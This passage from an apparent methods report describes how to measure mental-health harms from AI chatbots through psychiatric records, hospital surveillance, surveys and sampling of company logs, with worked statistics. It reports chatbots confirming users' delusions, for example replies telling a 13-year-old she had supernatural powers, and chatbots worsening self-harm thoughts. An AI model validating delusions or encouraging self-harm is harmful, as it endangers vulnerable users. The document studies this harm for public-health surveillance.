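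The researchers found 181 notes about 126 patients, or one note in 59,000. Two of them assessed the notes independently, discussed disagreements and judged the notes on 38 patients compatible with harm. Eleven of these patients had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. The other categories, such as mania and depression, had fewer than five patients each, and the researchers could not publish details that might identify anyone. Notes on 32 patients described seemingly helpful uses, such as companionship, and notes on 20 described practical tasks. Counting all 126 patients as cases of harm would have more than tripled the total.

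The 38 patients are 0.07% of the 53,974 patients. The researchers warn against reading the figures as an incidence rate. Nobody knows how many of the patients used chatbots, so a harm rate for chatbot users can't be calculated. The share of psychiatric patients whom chatbots harmed is also unknown, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and a note can't show how a patient would have fared without a chatbot.

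A rough comparison suggests that the notes may have missed most use of chatbots for mental health. If a quarter of the patients had used one this way, about the share of American adults who report doing so, there would have been some 13,500 users. Even if all 126 patients with a mention were among them, fewer than one user in 100 would have had a note about it. A quarter is probably too high for the early part of the period, and Danish patients may differ from American adults, but a much lower share would still leave a large gap. According to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, estimates of use in clinical populations are largely absent. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* describes a survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, 35% of whom said they had patients who used AI as an additional therapist. A psychologist with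 one such patient counts the same as one with many, so the survey doesn't give the share of patients either.

The number of notes describing potentially harmful use rose clearly over time, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Some rise was inevitable, since ChatGPT did not exist for the first three months of the period. In remarks published by Healthcare in Europe, Østergaard also thinks part of the increase probably came from greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. He fears that the problem is more common than most people think and calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". The low rate of mentions is consistent with that, but it can't show how many cases go unrecorded.

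A longer list of search terms would find more cases but also more false alarms. The Danish search included only one product name, so it would have missed a note that mentioned Replika, or one that said only "the app" or "an AI". Adding "Claude" and "Gemini" would also retrieve notes that mention a relative named Claude or a patient's star sign. A language model could sort the results, but someone would have to read a large random sample of notes containing none of the terms to find out how many cases the search had missed.

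### Asking patients

A standard question at intake would be a more direct way to find out about chatbot use. In a 2026 case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the patient's clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the main cause. They suggest that clinicians ask which models a patient uses, why, how often, and how this affects work and relationships. An emergency department would need something shorter, so staff could ask patients who have harmed themselves whether they used an AI chatbot in the past 30 days and, if so, whether they talked to it about hurting themselves.

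Adding a field to surveillance records for whether conversational AI was involved would be fairly easy. In 2019 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission added fields for alcohol and drug involvement to its National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), and raised the limit on case descriptions from 142 characters to 400. But NEISS coders copy only what clinicians have written, without interpreting it, so a new field would stay blank unless hospital staff asked about AI use.

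Some patients can't or won't answer, for example because they are unconscious, very agitated, or teenagers whose parents are in the room. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a British emergency department with delusions of grandeur, hallucinations and a week of total insomnia. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. Its replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. The hospital learned of the messages from the parents, so asking only the girl might have missed them.

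Patients who truthfully answer "yes" may also reveal too little. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of how psychiatric patients use language models, points out that some patients admit using a chatbot but don't disclose what they told it. A doctor who learns only that a patient uses ChatGPT has learned little, because a large share of the population uses it. The second question, about self-harm, therefore matters more than the first.

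Asking more patients about chatbots also increases the number of recorded cases. Suppose that 40,000 people a year go to the sampled hospitals after harming themselves, and that 5% of them would say they had discussed it with a chatbot. If staff ask 10% of patients in the first year and 40% in the second, recorded cases will rise from 200 to 800 although nothing about chatbots has changed. A news story about a chatbot death could lead staff to ask more patients within weeks.

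The record therefore needs a separate entry for whether staff asked. In each year of this example, 5% of the patients who were asked said "yes". But this percentage is reliable only if staff choose whom to ask more or less at random. If they begin with patients they already suspect of heavy chatbot use, the first year's percentage will be too high, and it will fall as they start to ask everyone else. Hospitals could avoid this by asking every eligible patient on randomly chosen days, which would also take less staff time than asking every day.

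### Interviewing a random subsample

Follow-back interviews can find cases that the records miss and provide the detail needed to grade the chatbot's role. The interviewers need to include both patients whose records mention a chatbot and a random sample of patients whose records don't. Without the random sample, the interviews can't show how many cases the records miss.

*Underreporting of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses by Workers* (2012), a report from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, describes a plan for a survey of this kind for people injured at work. Interviewers would try to reach every self-employed patient and farm worker in the sampled emergency departments, because both groups were small. They would select one in six of the other injured workers at small hospitals and one in 36 at very large ones. Each small hospital represented about 120 hospitals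 and each very large one about 22, so every worker selected this way would represent between 700 and 810 patients. A chatbot survey would likewise try to reach every patient whose record mentions a chatbot, and would sample the rest.

Suppose that 400 of the 40,000 self-harm records mention a chatbot, and that interviews confirm them all. Interviewers also select 1,000 of the other 39,600 patients at random and interview 400 of them, matching the 40% completion rate that NIOSH assumed. If 20 of those interviewed (5%) say they had discussed self-harm with a chatbot, about 1,980 cases are missing from the records. The total would be about 2,380 cases, and the recording probability would be 17% (400/2,380). Sampling error alone would give a range of about 1,100 to 2,800 missing cases, and clustering by hospital would widen it.

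The result depends heavily on who agrees to be interviewed. If 10% of the 600 patients who did not take part had discussed self-harm with a chatbot, the true share would be 8%, not 5%. CPSC completes investigations for only 11% of the NEISS cases it selects. At that rate, there would be 110 interviews instead of 400. People who have just attempted suicide may be harder to reach than people who fell off a ladder. Interviewers would also need clinical training and a way to get help for anyone still in danger.

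Age limits could exclude teenagers, the group that worries lawmakers most. NIOSH restricted its survey to patients aged 20 to 64, partly because getting parents' consent would have been complicated for the few minors involved. If a chatbot survey included teenagers but required a parent's consent, those who had hidden their conversations might refuse to take part or deny having had them.

Patients' imperfect memory is less of a problem in studying harm from chatbots than in studying most injuries, because many users still have the conversation. A patient who shows the interviewer the log can establish what the chatbot said and when. Patients who have deleted the log, or are ashamed of it, will probably be underrepresented among the cases with good evidence.

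### Deaths and diagnostic codes

Death registers are nearly complete, which makes them an excellent sampling frame, but a death certificate has little room for anything beyond the cause and manner of death. Coroners and medical examiners may learn about chatbot use from relatives, police or devices and record it in the case file. In the United States, the National Violent Death Reporting System combines death certificates with coroners' and police reports, and includes written summaries that researchers could search for mentions of chatbots. It is unclear whether this system, or any national coroner service, has added a standard field for chatbot use. Without such a field, a search would have the same weaknesses as the Danish search of psychiatric notes.

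Diagnostic codes don't show whether conversational AI was involved. The self-harm codes in ICD-10, the international classification that most health systems use, identify the method, such as poisoning or a sharp object, but not what the person had read or discussed beforehand. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. Clinicians therefore have to record such patients under existing conditions. A new code would help only if clinicians used it consistently.

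Investigating a random sample of suicides in depth would be slower but more informative than searching every file. If investigators examined the phones and medical histories of 1,000 people and found a chatbot involved in ten cases, the estimated share would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. They would need permission from families or a court to read the conversations. Families who suspect a chatbot was involved may be more willing to agree, which would push the estimate up.

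### Two precedents from drug surveillance

US agencies have used samples of emergency departments to count harms that standard records describe poorly. The older of two such systems, the Drug Abuse Warning Network (DAWN), began in 1972 and later moved to the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA). It ended in 2011, but SAMHSA rebuilt it in response to the opioid crisis.

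DAWN's staff read emergency records directly because diagnostic codes missed many drug cases and flagged many false ones, according to SAMHSA's *Drug and Alcohol Warning Network (DAWN)* (2024). They spent about 90% of their time on records that turned out not to be cases. Chatbot cases are likely to be much rarer than drug cases, so reading every record would waste even more time. SAMHSA planned to have software flag likely cases for a person to check, and estimated that the whole system would cost $14.75 million a year. The design included 128 hospitals, but SAMHSA's *2024 Drug Abuse Warning Network (DAWN) National Annual Estimates* (2025) used data from only 60.

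The earlier version of DAWN also collected records of drug-related deaths from medical examiners and coroners. SAMHSA dropped these records from the new version, which saved those offices an estimated 8,025 hours of work a year. A surveillance system for chatbot harm would face the same choice between reducing coroners' workload and covering deaths.

The second precedent began in 2003, when CDC, CPSC and the Food and Drug Administration added drug side effects to NEISS by having coders at 64 of its hospitals look for them in every emergency record. CDC's *Assessing the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* describes a 2004 test in which experts independently reviewed 4,561 records at six of the hospitals. They found 68 cases, of which the coders had reported 25. After weighting, the coders' sensitivity was 33%, compared with 82.6% in the 1997 pilot that covered all injuries. About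 92% of the cases the coders reported were real.

The coders caught only one of nine cases of bleeding linked to blood thinners, and three of 16 cases of low blood sugar linked to diabetes drugs. The treating doctors had noted the connection in the chart, but a coder may not have thought of bleeding as a drug reaction. Coders could miss chatbot cases in the same way if the diagnosis is "overdose" and the chatbot appears in one line of the patient's history. CDC responded with extra training and a simpler flow sheet. Such training improves the data but can also create a false upward trend, so a system for tracking chatbot harm would have to repeat the expert review regularly. The drug project excluded self-harm, so it could not also have served as that system.

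DAWN stopped collecting data on June 13, 2025, as part of an effort to match SAMHSA's work to the administration's priorities, according to the agency's *Drug Abuse Warning Network (DAWN)*. The Data Rescue Project's *Drug Abuse Warning Network (DAWN)*, an archive entry last changed in August 2026, still listed it as discontinued. The NEISS drug project has probably ended too, because adverse drug effects were among the injuries that CPSC was to stop recording in April 2025, according to the Reuters report in Carrier Management.

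Two other systems might include a question about chatbots or be searched for mentions of them. CPSC's planned replacement for NEISS may again include suicide attempts. CDC's National Syndromic Surveillance Program receives patients' stated reasons for emergency visits almost in real time, which would help in looking for sudden increases. However, SAMHSA notes that the program's data are not nationally representative, and the stated reasons are usually too short to mention a chatbot.

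### What 100 hospitals could yield

For simplicity, suppose that 100 sampled hospitals have equal size and weight, and that each has 400 visits a year for self-harm. The total of 40,000 visits is close to the roughly 38,000 that CPSC had expected its coders to report for 2025. If 1% of the records describe chatbot involvement, the sample will contain about 400 cases.

If the visits were independent, the 95% interval around 1% would run from 0.90% to 1.10%. But chatbot mentions would cluster by hospital, as toy injuries do in NEISS. Statisticians measure clustering with the *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, which is the share of all variation that comes from differences between hospitals. Clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate by the *design effect*:

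**design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)**

Here m is the number of patients per hospital. When NIOSH measured ρ among injured workers in NEISS hospitals, it was 0.01 for the patient's sex, 0.03 for self-employment, 0.15 for Hispanic ethnicity and 0.46 for whether workers' compensation was expected to pay. If ρ is 0.03, the design effect is 1 + 0.03 × 399, or about 13. The standard error is then:

**√(0.01 × 0.99 / 40,000 × 13) = 0.0018, or 0.18 percentage points**

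The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

| ρ | Design effect | 95% interval for the share | Interval in sampled cases | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90%–1.10% | 361–439 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.78%–1.22% | 313–487 | 11% |
| 0.03 | 13 | 0.65%–1.35% | 260–540 | 18% |
| 0.15 | 61 | 0.24%–1.76% | 96–704 | 39% |

Nobody has measured ρ for chatbot mentions. It would be about 0.03 if staff at a quarter of the hospitals asked about chatbots and recorded involvement in 4% of visits, while the other hospitals recorded none. Uneven asking therefore hides cases and also widens the interval. Real hospitals also have unequal weights. In NIOSH's design, these raised the variance by 34% despite efforts to even them out, which would make the intervals about 16% wider.

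CDC sets a useful minimum standard in its *Nonfatal Injury Data*, withholding national injury estimates that are based on fewer than 20 cases, fall below 1,200 after weighting, or have a coefficient of variation above 30%. The example stays within the 30% limit if ρ is 0.03 but exceeds it if ρ is 0.15. If only 0.1% of records described chatbot involvement, there would be 40 cases, and the coefficient would be 57% even with ρ at 0.03. The Danish notes suggest that the share could easily be that low unless staff ask about chatbot use.

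Reading more records at the same hospitals would add little, while doubling the number of hospitals would narrow the interval by 29%. With ρ at 0.03, coders could review a random 100 self-harm visits at each hospital instead of all 400, and the interval would be only 11% wider. The time saved might be better spent questioning patients and interviewing some of them later.

Trends are harder to measure than levels. With ρ at 0.03 and independent samples each year, recorded involvement would have to rise by about 56% before an analyst could rule out chance. Keeping the same hospitals each year, as NEISS mostly does, would lower that threshold. But if the share of hospitals that ask grew from a quarter to a half, recorded involvement would double from 1% to 2% with no change in harm, and the increase would be statistically significant. Among patients whom staff had asked, recorded involvement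 would still be 4%.

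## Surveying users and the public

Surveys can find harms that rarely lead to a hospital visit, such as dependence and fraud. They also cover every company's products at once and reach people who don't use chatbots. But they depend on what people notice, remember and admit, and the most serious harms are so rare that even a large survey finds few cases.

### What surveys add

Surveys are a good way to measure how many people use chatbots. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults whether they ever use one, and 51% said yes. The figure in February was 49%, a difference small enough to be chance. Adding up companies' user counts would not give this figure, because many people use several products and would be counted more than once. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which describes Pew's February survey, reports that 44% of adults used ChatGPT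 and about a quarter used Gemini. Surveys are less good at measuring how much people use chatbots. Four percent of adults said they use them "almost constantly", but an analyst can't convert that answer into hours or conversations.

Surveys can also measure exposure to fraud. Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining census counts with survey answers about scams to estimate how many people encounter cloned voices.

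Non-users provide a comparison, since some people harm themselves or become delusional without using a chatbot. Pew's February sample included 2,502 non-users, but they were older on average than the users. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 users, 600 of them under 30, and 1,000 non-users, 200 of them under 30. If 10% of the people under 30 and 2% of the older people have suicidal thoughts, and chatbots have no effect, the survey will find such thoughts in 68 users and 36 non-users. Comparing people of the same age would remove this difference.

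Prior illness is harder to adjust for. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that 27.7% of young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with 19.2% of all young people. People who turn to chatbots for support may therefore already have been less well.

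### Three ways to recruit respondents

Pew uses a panel, a standing group of people who answer surveys repeatedly. It recruits them by mailing invitations to a random sample of addresses from a US Postal Service file that covers 90% to 98% of the population, and asks the adult with the next birthday in each household to join. Pew then weights the answers to match the population on age, education, internet use and other characteristics.

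The cumulative response rate is 3%, the product of the rates at four stages. About 12% answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited to join the panel agreed, 40% of those who agreed were still active in February 2026, and 87% of the panelists sampled that month responded. A low rate does not by itself bias the results, because the weights correct for differences in the characteristics they include. But if people harmed by chatbots were half as likely to take part as otherwise similar people, the survey would find only about half of the harm, and comparing the sample with census figures would not reveal the error.

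Opt-in web panels recruit people who sign up, often through advertisements, to answer surveys for rewards. Nobody knows their chances of selection. Companies set quotas or weights so that the sample resembles the population in age and sex, but this doesn't correct false answers from careless respondents. In a 2022 experiment by Pew, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to hold a license to operate a nuclear submarine.

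A company can also show a survey to randomly chosen users inside its app. If the survey appears in one of every 1,000 sessions, someone who opens the app 30 times a month is about 30 times as likely to see it as someone who opens it once. The company knows how often each person uses the app, so it can correct for this by weighting the responses. But the survey can't reach people who quit the app after a frightening conversation.

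| Sample | Whom it can represent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Address-based panel | Nearly all adults living in households, including non-users | Few of those invited take part |
| Opt-in web panel | Only its own members, unless weighting removes all relevant differences | Unknown chances of selection, more careless or false answers |
| Random sample inside an app | Current users of one product | Misses former users, non-users and rival products |

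### What recent surveys found

GAO reported that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used chatbots for mental health advice in 2025. This figure almost certainly comes from the survey by McBain and colleagues, which has the same age range, year and result. RAND, a research institute, invited 1,727 young people from its address-based panel in November 2025, and 1,009 responded. RAND asked whether they had *ever* sought advice from a chatbot when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and 19.2% said yes, though some of them may have done so only before 2025. About 8% of all respondents sought such advice at least monthly.

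McBain and colleagues describe the 19.2% as an increase of almost half in a year, from 13.1%. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) dates the earlier survey to February and March 2025, so the gap was only about nine months. The earlier survey also drew on a second panel, asked about "generative AI" and did not mention stress. The share of all young people who sought such advice at least monthly was nearly the same in both surveys, at 8.6% and then 8.2%. The whole increase was therefore among people who sought it less than monthly, and the change in wording could easily have added some of them.

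McClain, Anderson and colleagues report that 12% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 in a fall 2025 Pew survey had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. The sample contained 1,458 teenagers, according to Courthouse News Service's *Survey*. The share works out to about 16% for ages 12 to 17 in RAND's November figures. The two results are fairly close, given that the questions differed.

Estimates for adults vary much more. Pew found in February 2026 that 10% of American adults used chatbots for emotional support. About a week later, the health research organization KFF (2026) found that 16% had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. KFF's question was broader and included people who only looked up symptoms. In the same survey, 9% had talked through personal concerns with AI as they might with a companion, which is close to Pew's result. The 24% that Stanford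 SPIRALS cites comes from a question about "mental health purposes". Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports a survey for George Mason University in which 53.6% used chatbots for stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. Almost anyone who asks a chatbot for help with a stressful task could answer yes to that question.

British estimates also differ. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* puts such use at 37% of adults. PIF's *Mind publishes new resources on impact of AI on mental health* cites a survey for the charity Mind, which found that one in five people had used chatbots this way in the past 12 months. The 12-month limit probably explains part of the gap.

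Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports a Gallup survey in which 25% of American adults had used AI for health information or advice.

| Survey | Date | Respondents | Question | Yes | Probability sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | Feb. 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Uses chatbots for emotional support | 10% | Yes |
| KFF | Feb.–Mar. 2026 | 1,343 US adults | Used AI for mental health information or advice in past year | 16% | Yes |
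| McBain and colleagues (RAND) | Feb.–Mar. 2025 | 1,058 Americans aged 12–21 | Sought AI advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% | Yes |
| McBain and colleagues (RAND) | Nov. 2025 | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21 | Ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice | 19.2% | Yes |
| McClain and colleagues (Pew) | Sept.–Oct. 2025 | 1,458 Americans aged 13–17 | Used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% | Yes |
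| Raynes and Maese (Gallup) | Oct.–Dec. 2025 | More than 5,500 US adults | Used AI for health information or advice | 25% | Yes |
| Mental Health UK | Oct.–Nov. 2025 | 2,000 UK residents aged 16+ | Used a chatbot to support mental health or wellbeing | 37% | Not stated |
| Open Minds (George Mason) | Dec. 2025 | 507 US adults | Uses chatbots for stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 53.6% | Unclear |

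Few surveys ask about harm. In the Gallup survey, 11% of people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days said it had given advice they believed was unsafe. People who recognize unsafe advice are probably less likely to follow it, and those who followed it without realizing the danger would have answered no.

Mental Health UK's poll used more direct questions. Among the roughly 740 respondents who had used chatbots for support, 9% said this had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and 11% said it had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis. That 11% is equivalent to 4% of all UK adults. National surveys in England have found a psychotic disorder in fewer than 1% of adults in a given year. The figures don't strictly conflict, because single symptoms are more common than disorders and the poll didn't limit answers to one year. Still, 4% is high enough to suggest that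 some respondents answered carelessly or understood "psychosis" loosely. The same caution applies to the 20% of users who said a chatbot had helped them avoid a mental health crisis.

Asking people for their opinions about harm is a poor substitute for asking whether they have experienced it. In Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, 36% of adults thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, and 17% thought the opposite. Many of the adults surveyed had never used a chatbot. Users' ratings are much more favorable. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that nearly all who used chatbots for health thought the information helpful. These ratings can miss harm, because a person whose delusion a chatbot has confirmed might also call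 it helpful.

### How many people a survey needs

Suppose a harm affects 1 in 1,000 users a year. A simple random sample of 10,000 users will contain 10 cases on average. If it contains exactly 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 cases per 1,000 users. The coefficient of variation is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of cases:

| Users in sample | Expected cases | Coefficient of variation | Chance of finding no cases |
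|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 2,605 (as in Pew's February survey) | 2.6 | 62% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 32% | Less than 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10% | Practically zero |

Even a survey of 10,000 users would therefore narrowly miss the 30% limit that CDC applies to its injury estimates. If the count rose from 10 to 20 the following year in a new sample of the same size, the increase would not quite be statistically significant.

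A real survey would need more people than this. Only about half of American adults use chatbots, so finding 10,000 users would take a sample of about 20,000. Weighting also reduces precision. Pew's margin of error in February was 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a simple random sample of the same size. With the same loss of precision, 10,000 weighted respondents would provide about as much information as 7,300 unweighted ones. A cheaper design would ask everyone a few short questions, then give the long questionnaire to all heavy users and a random fraction of the rest.

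If a survey finds no cases at all, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit for the true share. When a harm affects a share p of users, the chance that a random sample of n users contains no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives:

**upper 95% limit ≈ 3 / n**

If a survey of 1,000 users finds no cases, the true share could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or about 400,000 of the roughly 135 million American adults who use chatbots. If a survey of 10,000 users finds none, the share could still be as high as 3 in 10,000.

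### How false answers swamp rare events

Suppose a survey of 10,000 users includes 10 who have experienced the harm. All 10 report it, but 1% of the other 9,990 also say yes because they misread the question, joke or click at random. The survey will record about 110 cases, 11 times the true number. False negatives can't offset this, because at most 10 people can wrongly say no. Correcting for misclassification would require a very precise estimate of the share of false answers, which survey researchers rarely have.

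This problem was central to a 1990s dispute over how often people use guns in self-defense. The criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz surveyed nearly 5,000 American adults by telephone in 1993. About 1.3% said they had used a gun in self-defense in the past year, which implied 2.5 million people nationwide. The government's National Crime Victimization Survey implied only about 100,000 defensive uses a year.

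David Hemenway, a health policy researcher at Harvard, argued in 1997 that false answers could explain most of the gap. If the true share were 0.1%, only 1.2% of respondents would have to answer wrongly to produce the result. Hemenway also noted that the survey answers implied defenders believed they had shot some 200,000 people a year, about twice the number that emergency departments treated for all gunshot wounds. Kleck countered that the government survey's estimate was too low because it never asked directly about guns and people who had carried a gun illegally would not tell a federal interviewer.

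The two surveys differed in the order of their questions. In the government survey, interviewers first ask about crimes and then ask only the victims how they responded, so someone who reports no crime can't falsely report a defensive gun use. Researchers surveying chatbot users could first ask whether respondents had harmed themselves in the past year, and then ask only those who had whether a chatbot played a part. If 500 of the 10,000 users had harmed themselves, including the 10 true cases, a 1% error rate among the other 490 would add about five false cases instead of 100. However, this order would miss true cases among people who deny having harmed themselves.

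Follow-up questions can remove more errors. Researchers can ask respondents who say yes for the date, the product, the chatbot's reply and whether they needed treatment, which helps to catch random clicks and events from earlier years. In validation interviews, a clinician goes through the event again with the respondent. If clinicians interviewed all 110 people who said yes to the direct question, confirmed the 10 true cases and rejected 95 of the 100 false ones, the estimate would fall from 110 to 15.

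Finding people who wrongly said no is much harder. If clinicians also interviewed 500 of the 9,890 people who said no and found no cases, up to 0.6% of the 9,890, or about 59 people, could still be missed cases by the rule of three. Interviews also can't confirm every yes. Kleck and Gertz had supervisors call back everyone who reported a defensive gun use, but a call can only show that someone repeats the story. For chatbots, a saved conversation or a medical record would be better evidence.

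### Memory, shame and missing people

People often remember an event as more recent than it was, so a question about the past year also picks up some older events. A shorter window reduces the problem but yields fewer cases. If a harm affects 1 in 1,000 users a year, a question about the past 30 days would find fewer than one case on average among 10,000 users. Researchers can also interview the same people repeatedly and exclude events they have already reported.

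Shame, by contrast, leads people to underreport. In RAND's November survey, 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. They did report it in the survey, which is some evidence that people will disclose such use online, but admitting to self-harm is harder. People generally admit more in a questionnaire they complete alone than to an interviewer.

Minors can usually take part only if a parent agrees. RAND recruited minors through adults on its panel, who consented before the minors did. Parents who know of a problem may refuse, but asking only the parents would probably be worse. In the Human Line Project accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, 12 of the 13 people under 18 had reported their own experience. The group is small and self-selected, but it suggests that parents may not know about the problem.

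Some people are too ill to respond. Pew's panel excludes people living in institutions, and someone having a psychotic episode at home is unlikely to complete a questionnaire. A survey can ask relatives about them, as the Human Line Project did. Of its 90 second-hand accounts, 40 came from parents, siblings or children and 27 from partners.

In a probability sample, reports about relatives need a special weight. If a survey asks adults about their siblings, a man with four adult siblings has four chances of being reported, while a man with one has only one. The analyst therefore divides the weight of each report by the number of siblings who could have made it.

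The same method could count deaths, but it would miss anyone with no living siblings. Sampling death certificates and interviewing the next of kin is more efficient, because every interview then concerns a death. The US National Center for Health Statistics ran such a survey in 1993. Relatives can describe how someone behaved, but may know nothing about the person's conversations with a chatbot.

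### Following the same people over time

Interviewing the same people repeatedly, as a panel, suits slow harms such as dependence. Suppose that 130 of 2,600 users (5%) are dependent in one year and 130 are dependent in the next. A panel could show whether the same 130 had stayed dependent, or had all recovered while 130 others became dependent. Two separate samples could not distinguish these cases, because the prevalence is 5% in both. In the first case the harm lasts longer, and in the second it affects twice as many people.

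Panels also measure change more precisely, because each person serves as their own comparison. If the correlation between people's answers in the two years is r, then:

**standard error of the change = standard error in one year × √(2 × (1 − r))**

With 2,600 users and a prevalence of 5%, the standard error for one year is 0.43 percentage points. Independent samples in two years could detect a change as small as about 1.2 points. A panel that surveys the same users both years could detect a change as small as about 0.65 points if the correlation between their answers (r) is 0.7.

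A panel that includes non-users can record their mental health before they start using a chatbot. In Pew's February survey, 21% of non-users thought they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year, which would be roughly 500 people in a sample of that size. If loneliness rose after they started, but not among similar people who never started, that would be stronger evidence of harm than any single survey could provide. It would not be proof, because people may start using a chatbot just after a divorce or job loss.

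The main weakness of a panel is dropout. If dependent users leave more often than others, dependence will appear to decline. Adding new members each year helps, as does comparing the earlier answers of those who left and those who stayed. Asking members about craving and withdrawal every few months may also lead some of them to cut down, which would gradually make the panel less typical of other users.

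### Asking respondents for their conversations

In data donation, respondents download their chat history from the company and share some or all of it with researchers. Researchers therefore don't need the company to choose the sample or give them the data. The logs can show what the chatbot said and when, how much a person used it, and whether their survey answers were accurate. A respondent who uses three chatbots can donate all three histories, which no single company could provide. Moore and colleagues used donated logs, but only from people who had reported harm.

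Donors drawn from a probability panel would be more informative because researchers would also have survey answers from the people who refused. They could check whether donors were younger, less distressed or lighter users, and adjust the weights. But weights can't correct for differences that appear only in the conversations. Suppose that 3% of 2,600 users have had a dangerous conversation, and that 10% of them agree to donate, compared with 20% of the others. The researchers would receive about 512 histories, of which only eight (1.5%, half the true share) would contain a dangerous conversation.

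No consent rate seems to be available for a probability sample of chatbot users. In studies of social media, far more people have said they would donate their data than have done so, partly because downloading and uploading the files takes effort. KFF found that 41% of adults who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information to it, but 77% of all adults were concerned about the privacy of such information. Sharing a test result with a chatbot is also different from giving researchers months of private conversations.

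Researchers could make it easier to donate chats with software that runs on the respondent's own device, removes names and lets the respondent delete passages before sending the rest. Deletions protect privacy but may remove evidence of harm, so the software should at least record how much the respondent removed. Respondents may also have deleted chats long before the survey, or used a temporary mode that leaves no history. As with follow-back interviews, researchers need a way to get help for anyone in danger. They should explain this before respondents agree to take part, though it may lead some people at risk to refuse.

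## Sampling conversations held by AI companies

A company that runs a chatbot already holds the conversations that survey researchers would have to ask for. It can sample a million of them almost as easily as a thousand, so rare events are easier to study than in a survey. But it still has to find the few dangerous conversations, and it rarely learns what happened to the user afterwards.

### What the logs contain and lack

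Logs normally record both sides of a conversation, the time, the account and the model version. They give a nearly complete measure of exposure to one service, which neither hospital records nor surveys can provide. Companies already use them to track ordinary use over time. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, describes OpenAI data in which practical advice has overtaken writing and now makes up 28.1% of requests.

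A conversation log ends when the user stops writing. If a woman tells ChatGPT that she plans to take an overdose and then sends nothing more, she may have fallen asleep, phoned a friend, opened another chatbot or died. The log looks the same in all four cases unless she comes back and tells the chatbot what happened. Logs can therefore show how often users express suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot replies badly, but not how many people are hurt.

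A company also sees only its own part of a person's chatbot use. If someone does homework with ChatGPT and confides their troubles to a companion on Character.AI, OpenAI's logs will show only the homework.

Users' ages are uncertain too. OpenAI estimates from behavior and other signals whether a user is under 18, and adults it misclassifies can confirm their age (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Suppose that 10% of users are teenagers, and that such a system correctly labels 90% of them but also labels 5% of adults as teenagers. A third of the users labeled as teenagers would then be adults, and any difference in risk between the age groups would look smaller than it is.

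### From a log to a published rate

An analyst starts by defining the sampling frame, for example every conversation that US users with personal accounts held on one service in 2026. The analyst has to decide whether to include voice chats, temporary chats and workplace accounts. The analyst then draws conversations or users at random throughout the year, because exams, a holiday or the release of a new model could make a single week unrepresentative.

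A language model applies the case definition to every sampled conversation and flags possible cases. This classifier has to distinguish a user planning an attack from one writing a thriller. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people also talk about violence in fiction, history and politics.

People then read a random sample of the conversations and decide which ones are cases, since there are too many to read them all. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Estimating the rate of cases requires less reading than finding every user in trouble, and a few thousand randomly chosen conversations can be enough.

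Finally, the analyst weights each reviewed conversation by the number of conversations it represents. The published estimate should include its uncertainty interval, the case definition, the classifier version and a list of what the sampling frame excludes.

### Checking the conversations that the classifier did not flag

Statisticians call this design *two-phase sampling*, in which an inexpensive, error-prone test on a large sample is followed by a careful test on part of it. Suppose a company samples 1,000,000 conversations and the classifier flags 5,000. Reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find 300 cases. They also read 5,000 of the other 995,000 conversations and find two more.

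| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Cases found | Weight | Estimated cases | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 5 | 1,500 | 5,250 |
| Unflagged | 995,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 199 | 398 | 79,170 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 302 | | 1,898 | 84,420 |

The estimate is 1,898 cases, or 0.19% of conversations. The last column measures the sampling error in each group:

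**variance = N² × p × (1 − p) / n**

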